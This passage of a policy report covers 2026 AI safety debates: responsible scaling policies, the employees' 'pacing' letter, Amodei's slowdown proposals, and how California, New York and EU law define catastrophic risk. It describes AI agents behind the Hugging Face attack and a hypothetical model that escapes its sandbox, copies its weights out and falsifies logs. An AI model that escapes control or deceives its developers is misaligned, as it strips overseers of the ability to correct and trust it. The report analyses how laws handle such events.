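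NC12 would probably have failed even if it hadn't mentioned superintelligence. Governments with large majorities routinely reject amendments they did not write. On the same day, the government's majority also rejected two conventional national security amendments. One would have required a register of hostile foreign powers and lost by 258 votes to 151. The other would have required a strategy to reduce dependence on foreign technology and lost by 255 to 77 (Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

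In July parliamentarians complained that the UK cyber bill had an "AI-shaped hole" (Howse 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). After the summer's AI break-ins, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones again proposed an AI kill switch in the Lords, calling it a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). Another peer, Lionel Tarassenko, wanted to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers.

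ControlAI had not reduced its demands to fit the cyber bill. In September it drafted a separate ban for Sobel, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to British security by overpowering or evading human authorities. This bill would prohibit the development of such systems, which NC12 would not. The campaigners therefore used much the same security language for a modest demand and a sweeping one. The cyber bill's focus on networks and essential services seems to have limited NC12 more than the word "security" did.

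On 19 October the government put forward its own AI amendment to the cyber bill. Ministers said it would help them understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, and that later regulations would set out the details after consultation with industry (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a broader power to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever they are based. If Parliament passes it, officials could gain a legal route to the kind of testing that the AI Security Institute now does by invitation.

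## Did "responsible scaling" and "pacing" displace the demand for a pause?

British officials don't have that power yet, so they still depend on what AI companies agree to, and the companies mostly restrict their models under rules they wrote themselves. The best-known of these rules are responsible scaling policies, in which a developer says that once its models reach set levels of capability, it will continue development or release them only with certain safeguards in place. ("Scaling" means training bigger models with more data and computing power.) The term "responsible scaling" appeared in September 2023, six months after FLI's open letter asked for a pause. In July 2026 employees of the leading companies began to talk about "pacing" instead. Both terms came from developers and researchers close to them, who thought these approaches were more practical than a pause. Campaigners for a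 pause had to work out whether the companies were offering part of what they wanted or a substitute for it.

### How a scaling policy works

The idea of responsible scaling came from ARC Evals, a nonprofit project that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023, and ARC Evals set out the general scheme a week later.

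Suppose a company worries that a future model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It defines that ability in advance as a capability threshold and designs tests for it. It lists the safeguards such a model would need, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security good enough to stop criminals from stealing the model. It then repeats the tests as it trains larger models. If a model gets close to the threshold, the company has promised to stop until the safeguards are ready, but it carries on if they already are.

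Anthropic based its levels on the ones laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed its 2023 models at level 2 and acknowledged that it would have to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. In May 2025 it applied level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons. The policy led Anthropic to tighten its safeguards at least once, but not to pause training.

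Governments took up the idea quickly. Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, the British government published a list of safety practices for AI companies that began with "responsible capability scaling". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this type, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. In a statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic called its policy the first of its kind and asked governments to enforce openness about such plans. Most companies copied the structure under other names, such as OpenAI's "Preparedness Framework" and Google DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework".

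### A pause with conditions, or permission to continue?

ARC Evals hoped responsible scaling policies (RSPs) would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry about catastrophe, and supporters saw them as a pragmatic compromise. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Jacob Coxon's warning in 2026, went further in an October 2023 essay titled "RSPs are pauses done right". He argued that a good policy already contained a pause, with stated conditions for starting and ending it. He also thought companies would more readily promise to stop at a future danger point than agree to stop immediately.

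Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with ARC Evals on the idea and is married to Anthropic's president, wrote the same month that the world would pause now if it were up to him, but he regarded scaling policies as a good compromise with people who saw less danger. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC Evals' parent organisation, believed that strong policies could greatly reduce the risk, but that voluntary ones were no substitute for regulation.

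Siméon Campos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, considered the policies worse than risk management in older industries, where a company has to say how much risk is acceptable and then show that its own risk is below that level. He thought the name "responsible scaling" was misleading and proposed "voluntary safety commitments" instead. Others, including Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour in "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy", objected that calling the policies a middle ground made a moratorium look extreme.

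The critics were right that the policies changed more than the wording. According to the pause letter, developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident the risks will be manageable. Under a scaling policy, a company may continue until its own tests reveal a danger it can't handle. If the tests miss a danger, the company may therefore keep going, whereas under the letter's rule it would still have to wait until it was confident. But Hubinger also had a point, because the letter set a minimum length for the pause but only loosely described what would justify ending it.

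### What became of the promise to stop

Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor and Transformer reported that it dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This exception makes the promise much weaker, because a company is most tempted to cut corners when a rival is close behind. Anthropic's position isn't absurd, because if a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one may end up with the most powerful model. But a pause that depends on being well ahead is not the pause Hubinger defended in 2023.

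OpenAI's promises had been loose for longer. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) classifies the provisions of the version published in April 2025 by how strongly they bind the people who run the company. A provision can demand, request, encourage or allow an action, and only a demand obliges them to take it.

They found no demands in OpenAI's framework. It requests systematic tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards when a model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability. The chief executive appoints that group and can reject its advice or decide without it, though a board committee may reverse his decision. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system.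 It would first have to confirm this rigorously, admit the change publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other company.

Some of the study's criticism is less persuasive. Coggins and colleagues call the framework "nothing more than a PDF file", but by that standard no voluntary policy could require anything. OpenAI's decision to stop using the label "medium" is weak evidence for their claim that it "encourages" the release of moderately dangerous models. They also say that Sam Altman co-leads the board's safety committee, which was true when OpenAI set it up in May 2024, but he left that September. Their main finding still holds. Under the framework, only the board can stop Altman from releasing a model against his advisers' recommendation.

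### The employees' letter

Both companies' exceptions exist because neither wants to stop while its rivals continue. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from employees of AI companies, started from the same problem. It said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down on its own, and that the world lacked the tools to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

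In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz admired the letter's drafting. He argued that it attracted signatures partly by asking for preparation rather than action, using "pacing" instead of "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown", and not spelling out the threat to human survival. He quotes a count from the day of publication that found almost 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with about 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff. These figures are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

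People who disagreed about pausing could sign the same sentence. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, but a colleague who signed as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

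The choice of "pace" was new even for Anthropic. In June, the company had urged the major laboratories to consider a coordinated pause, according to *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, a Reuters story in The Business Times. "Pause" may have been Reuters' word, but the letter that Anthropic's chief executive signed in July did not use it.

### From an essay to a bill

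In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law got in the way. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step, and added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical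 progress".

He also said that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He wrote that models were then so weak that using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but FLI's letter proposed using the time for developers and independent experts to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. They could have started on that with the models of 2023.

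Altman had already used the word "pace" after the Hugging Face attack, which he said had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September he agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. He said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at the company for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

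Anthropic's first draft bill was modest. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg story from October, reports that the bill would let the government block a model's release only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI had criticised almost the same figures in state laws on incident reporting.

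On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for much more. Press accounts the next day and after, including InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), describe five rules:

1. Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models.
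3. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The authorities could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

States could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. Amodei also wanted tighter controls on the export of chips to China, partly so that American companies could be more careful. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

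Anthropic also took its own steps, postponing the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on better ones. But it had released two frontier models earlier in November. According to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, Anthropic and OpenAI both explained such releases by saying they meant to pace their work, not stop it.

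### How the demands compare with the pause letter

| Text | What triggers a stop or delay | How long | Who decides | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's pause letter, March 2023 | Nothing further: an immediate stop to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | AI laboratories, or governments if they refuse | A verifiable pause, with a government moratorium as a fallback |
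| Anthropic's first scaling policy, September 2023 | Models outgrow the company's safeguards | Until the safeguards catch up | Anthropic | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability without sufficient safeguards | Until the safeguards are sufficient | The chief executive, subject to the board | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Inadequate safeguards, if Anthropic also has a significant lead | No fixed period | Anthropic | Voluntary |
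| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | None yet | None yet | Left open | None yet: the letter asks for tools that would make it possible |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Capabilities advance faster than safety work | Not fixed, though he hopes to gain a year or two | Companies and governments | Outside evaluators, at first by voluntary agreement |
| Amodei's proposal, November 2026 | Each more capable model, and any model that passes set limits without matching safeguards | 60 to 90 days for the first, until safeguards improve for the second | Lawmakers set the rules and the authorities apply them | Legal power to block training or use |

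The November proposal is closer to the pause letter on enforcement than any of the texts between them, because it would let a government stop an unwilling company. Its waiting period would also apply again with every more capable model, whereas FLI's letter asked for a single pause of at least six months. But like the scaling policies, the proposal lets companies continue by default, and its effect would depend heavily on who sets the limits and how high they are. Amodei calls it an early outline.

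### "You hit the brakes"

Nate Soares of MIRI went through the July letter clause by clause and accused its signatories of "softpedaling". The letter opens by saying that AI could help create a much better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares replied that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, nobody would begin by praising the commute, and the authorities would close the bridge. He also thought "emerging risks" was evasive, because readers would think of models that break into other companies, while some signatories meant the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought this was the right choice because it let more people sign.

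Critics of the November proposal focused on the numbers. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. In response to Anthropic's 14-day wait, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. If the critical period of self-improvement took six generations of Claude, as he supposes for the sake of argument, six such waits would add 84 days.

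On the same assumption, the wait that Amodei wants written into law would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the "extra year or two" he hoped for in September. The real delay would probably be much shorter, because a company could continue its research with the previous model. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, similarly complained in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that nothing in the proposal would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically.

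Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, raised the more basic objection that nobody knows how to tell reliably whether a particular model will be dangerous. They argued that officials who approve models one at a time might therefore only give companies "a stamp of approval". If they are right, better thresholds won't help. Bernie Sanders, who wants a pause and a ban, said that a driver heading for a cliff should "hit the brakes" rather than just ease off the accelerator.

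### The concession that advocates had waited for

Mowshowitz thought the July letter was softer than the situation deserved, but still called it the most important open letter in years. It gave him more hope that humanity would survive, partly because he hadn't known that so many employees would sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, also became more optimistic, though he described his probabilities as guesses.

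Their case rests on who endorsed a slowdown. The leading companies ignored the pause letter in 2023, but by September 2026 the heads of three of them had publicly agreed that development should slow down, and one later asked for a law that could stop his own company's training runs. Companies will now find it harder to dismiss a slowdown as unrealistic. A government that wants one will also need ways to check what everyone is training, whether it calls the policy pacing or a pause, so work on those tools would help both camps.

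But the concession came with an argument against the larger demand. Mowshowitz had complained about this habit before, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his review of an earlier Amodei essay. He said Amodei presented himself as the sensible middle between two extremes and used "doomerism" to discredit people more worried than he was. Critics had made much the same complaint about scaling policies in 2023.

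### Is it about money?

In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suspect that the slowdown has more to do with the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were rapidly spending investors' money. If all the big companies slowed down together, each could spend less on training without falling behind. They call this "cartelization" and think governments could use existing laws instead of panicking.

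The incentive is real, and Amodei admits that some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties. But a company that only wanted to save money would have little reason to ask for evaluators in its offices or a government veto over its training runs. The November essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a reputation for caution might have been valuable, but this timing doesn't settle the question of motive. The shares rose about 8 per cent on the day the essay appeared, but shares in other AI companies were also fluctuating, so the rise shows little about what investors thought of the proposal. A selfish motive wouldn't make the rules bad, though it is a good reason to let somebody other than the companies write them.

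### Who still asks for a pause?

Neither term displaced the demand for a pause. Groups that refused the companies' vocabulary kept their demands, and some lawmakers joined them. FLI was pressing Washington for a "verifiable pause" in 2026, and PauseAI still wanted a treaty. The bill that Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September includes both a pause and a ban. Common Dreams reported that Yassamin Ansari called for both again in November, shortly after protesters in London held a March Against AI Extinction.

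Meanwhile, the companies' position moved towards the advocates'. Anthropic first promised to stop if necessary, then added a large exception to that promise, and later proposed legal limits on everyone. Better models and the Hugging Face attack are a more plausible explanation for this change than any choice of words.

Officials are the group most likely to have replaced the demand for a pause with a demand for scaling policies. In 2023 the British government asked companies for such policies, not for a pause. It might not have sought a pause anyway, since it wanted AI investment and showed no sign of planning a moratorium, but the policies gave it a request that companies would accept. Advocates made similar calculations. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that many of them, including Anthropic, had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and export controls. He said these were not enough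 but had "felt like all that was possible". People can limit their demands for that reason without adopting anyone else's vocabulary.

Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, wants the debate to "stop taking its cues from the AI industry". He was responding in November to Meta's head of AI, who had warned about losing control of superintelligence without saying that Meta should slow down. Fithian proposed instead to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate with China. That option gets little consideration when people argue about whether a company should wait 14 days or 90, even if nobody intends to exclude it.

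Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects for regulation to change when Democrats take over both houses in January, although Trump could still resist. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought Amodei's November essay was very good but didn't believe Anthropic would act on it. The only federal bill the company had supported was the October draft, which would also have overridden some state laws. As a test, Bullock proposed that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

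## What is lost or kept when a risk is defined in law?

Whoever writes the bill that Bullock has in mind will have to define what it should prevent. "Human extinction" is useless as a legal test, because no courts would exist afterward to apply it. Drafters therefore look for a smaller harm that a company can foresee and an official can measure.

California's SB 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, shows how much the wording of a risk can change between a warning and a bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, opens with a warning from current and former employees of AI companies about "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". Two months later, the legislature passed the bill with a warning about "novel threats to public safety and security" instead.

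### From extinction to $500 million

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), centers on the term "critical harm". This covers mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covers mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill sets no number for "mass" casualties. A last clause adds other grave harms of comparable severity, so the definition can include dangers the drafters hadn't thought of.

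The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, build in a way to shut their models down and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that codified commitments the large companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, so a better definition of harm would probably not have prevented the veto.

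### Fifty people or a billion dollars

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Its central term, in the copy published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

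- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 mentions evading control, which SB 1047's definition of critical harm did not, so in this respect its definition is closer to what safety advocates fear. But SB 53 has no open-ended clause and does not bar developers from releasing a dangerous model. It mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain incidents.

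The definition includes extinction, because extinction would kill more than 50 people, but it doesn't distinguish a danger to 51 people from a danger to everyone. It also requires a single incident, which leaves out a gradual loss of control in which people hand over one decision after another for years. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government and falls in share prices, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its analysis of SB 53.

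New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), known as the RAISE Act. It set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened a veto unless legislators replaced the whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

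The final version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate (2026), was a compromise. It copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, which lowered the threshold from 100 victims to 51 and added evading control to the definition. The ban on dangerous deployment was removed. The highest penalty fell from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

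### "Systemic risk" in Europe

The EU's AI Act (2024) defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through other products that use the model. The definition doesn't require a minimum number of deaths.

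Because this is so broad, companies needed to know what to test for. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

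People worried about present harms got less of what they wanted. Early drafts of the code also required every company to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies need only consider.

| Law and term | What it covers | Threshold | Does loss of control count? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, "critical harm" (vetoed) | Weapons, attacks on infrastructure, serious crimes by a model with limited oversight, comparable harms | Mass casualties or, for most categories, $500 million in damage | Yes, as an incident, if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Reasonable care, ability to shut down, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk, reports within 72 hours |
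| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" (in force) | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes, as a risk to plan for. As an incident, only if it injures or kills someone or involves certain kinds of deception | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, but with reports within 72 hours and registration with a state office |
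| EU AI Act and code, "systemic risk" (in force) | Harm to health, safety, security, rights or society from the most capable models | None for harm. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations are covered | Yes, the code names it | Assess and reduce the risks, protect the model, report serious incidents |

### A model escapes and does nothing

Suppose a company large enough to fall under all four laws sells a model in California, New York and the EU. A copy of the model working on the company's own software gets out of its sandbox. It sends its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server and runs there for two days before an engineer finds it and shuts it down. It has stolen nothing else and hurt nobody.

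SB 1047 would probably have required the company to report the incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. The bill's list of incidents includes the escape of a model's weights and a model doing things no user asked for. The company could still have argued that a harmless escape did not "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, but that would have been hard to defend when the model had just shown it could get out. The shutdown rule would have helped less because it covered only copies that the developer controlled.

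SB 53 requires no incident report if a model escapes its sandbox simply by finding a gap. Theft or escape of the weights, or loss of control of a model, counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. But if the model deceived the company, for instance by falsifying its activity logs, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, the company must report it within 15 days. If no report is required, the company must still follow whatever its own framework requires for such events. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, so officials might learn of the escape months later.

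**The RAISE Act** requires nothing until January 2027. From then on it leads to the same result, except that the company would have 72 hours rather than 15 days to report the deceptive version.

The EU's code is the only text in force that clearly calls for prompt reporting of the simple escape. It treats a model copying its own weights to an outside system as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days. A company that hasn't signed could argue that it doesn't have to report the escape, because the Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm to people, property, the environment, infrastructure or rights. It would still have to assess and reduce the risk, though. The EU's position is also less clear if the company has never put the model on the market.

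The Hugging Face attack was a real case much like this one, though it involved a crime. Nobody was reported hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so SB 53 as worded probably required a report only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes. Mackenzie Arnold's complaint about the thresholds in California and New York is therefore largely right, although a single injury caused by loss of control would also require a report. The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) says people were largely treating the attack as "a giant oopsie we can learn from".

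### Should SB 1047 have mentioned extinction?

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the drafters of SB 1047 conceded too much before anyone voted on it. He complained in 2025 that the bill alluded to extinction very faintly at most. He wanted it to say that it addressed a looming danger described by scientists and industry leaders, and to have rules designed around that danger. In his view, the actual bill implied that nobody could talk about AI killing everyone and be taken seriously, and that yearly safety reports would more or less solve the problem. He also suspects that it turned politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance against what looked to them like regulation of an ordinary technology industry.

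Soares is right about the text. The closest it comes is a finding that AI "not properly subject to human controls" might be used to create new threats, such as weapons of mass destruction. But he understates what the bill contains. A duty to withhold a dangerous model goes much further than a yearly report, and neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act kept that duty.

One of Soares's critics replied that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack and would have won over nobody who opposed SB 1047. The critic thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, even though it fell far short of what was needed. Soares partly agreed. He recalled expecting his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he admitted this might be hindsight.

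Wiener and Soares were partly arguing about different parts of a law. A bill's findings explain why legislators acted, while its definitions and duties determine what a company must do. SB 53's findings mention "loss of control" and New York's don't, yet both laws define catastrophic risk and reportable incidents the same way. So Wiener could have mentioned extinction in the findings without changing any of the duties. That would have met Soares's wish for plain speaking, though not his wish for different rules, and it would have lost the bill some political support.

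Different rules need a test that someone can apply before a disaster. Hochul's complaint about specificity shows how a governor can use vagueness as a reason to weaken a bill, and a court may refuse to punish a company that could not have known what the law required. But a drafter can be precise about loss of control without using a number of deaths as the test or waiting for somebody to get hurt. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both made an escape reportable if it raised the risk of disaster, and the EU's code simply names the event.

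### Do lawmakers widen a definition later?

Defenders of narrow definitions often say that legislators can expand them later. California's law requires a yearly review of which models and developers it covers, but not of what counts as a catastrophe, and the state's technology department can only make recommendations to the legislature. New York's regulators can write rules, a difference noted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The state's new office can add reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, so it could perhaps require reports of harmless escapes without a new law.

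The clearest attempt to widen the legal definition is in Congress. In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives. It keeps California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but a loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. The model's escape in the example would count on two grounds, because the bill also covers taking the weights without permission. Roman Yampolskiy, who helped popularise the term "AI safety", told the Los Angeles Times that the bill was a "positive step".

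Obernolte introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, but he and Trahan had published a draft of their wider AI package in early June, so the attack may not explain the wording. The bill doesn't define "loss of control" either, so companies and officials could disagree about whether a model that briefly left its sandbox was ever out of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, welcomes the fact that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm, but adds that the government could "still only act on large events".

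The bill is narrower in other ways. Officials could raise the amounts of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a company under the law, but not lower them. The bill also treats a catastrophic risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Unlike the 50-person threshold, this test takes account of how large a catastrophe would be, but a company hoping to cure cancer could use it to justify a great deal of risk. The federal rules would also replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Trahan's office. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing.

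Two more sets of drafters have since used California's definition and changed little of it. If advocates accept a weak definition in the first law, later laws may therefore repeat it.

### How "red lines" became "critical concerns"

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, worked with a colleague from the retailer Zalando on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control.

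Metzinger says that the group's chair, a former president of Nokia, gently asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and others who wanted a positive vision then insisted on removing "red lines" as well. The guidelines the Commission published in April 2019 used the phrase "critical concerns" instead. In an article published in English as *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger called the result "ethical white-washing", although he thought it was the best document of its kind in the world.

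The published guidelines support his account of the wording. They have a section on "critical concerns", and AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* confirms that both disputed expressions are missing. But he slightly overstates his case when he says that nothing non-negotiable remains. The guidelines state that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and not subject to trade-offs. His own slides for the European Parliament, *AI at the service of society* (2019), acknowledge that in some situations no trade-off is ethically acceptable.

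Metzinger is the main source for the account of who asked for the changes. His account is plausible, because AlgorithmWatch counted 26 industry representatives in the group, including lobbyists, and only four experts in ethics. Häggström (2019) shared his disappointment but is not an independent witness, because he had helped Metzinger draft passages that the group left out. *Algorithmic accountability*, by the digital rights group Access Now, is more useful. Access Now had a representative among the 52, and after the guidelines appeared it urged the Commission to set Europe's red lines, which suggests it didn't think the guidelines had done so.

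Some of what Metzinger wanted later became law. In June 2019 the same experts recommended a ban on scoring people on a mass scale, and the AI Act made certain kinds of social scoring illegal from February 2025. The softer word had not prevented a ban, though it took almost six years and a different institution, the EU's legislature, to get one. The Act doesn't cover autonomous weapons because it exempts military uses. Metzinger had also wanted Europe to rule out AI that people can't control. This is now one of the code's four systemic risks, so a company must assess it and keep it to a level that the company can justify as acceptable.

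## When is a partial win worth a change of language?

Thomas Metzinger failed to keep his red lines in the guidelines, but he then told the public what he had wanted and how the guidelines fell short. Other people who settle for less never mention that they wanted more. Some AI safety advocates regard this silence as ordinary political tact, and others call it lying.

### Is it dishonest to ask for less?

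Leahy and Alfour (2023) made the accusation in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, after discussing a moratorium with AI safety researchers, investors and politicians. They kept hearing the same reasoning from people who would like AI development to stop but think this is infeasible. These people ask for something feasible instead, and keep quiet about wanting a stop so that they will be taken seriously. Leahy and Alfour think that hiding a belief "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is a lie, whatever the intention.

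Leahy and Alfour also think it is bad strategy for people who want to halt AI development to keep quiet about it. Politicians then conclude that hardly anyone wants a halt, and the few who speak up look like a fringe. They say this happened to them many times, because so many researchers were praising responsible scaling policies instead. They wanted well-known research organisations and funders to announce together that a sane world would halt development, though they admitted that people who speak openly would lose some influence at first.

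Many readers rejected the definition. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Leahy and Alfour also posted the essay, one reader argued that someone who would prefer a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, so long as he doesn't mislead people about his preference elsewhere. Another reader noted that a person who takes iron supplements and never mentions it leaves others with a false belief, but nobody would call him a liar.

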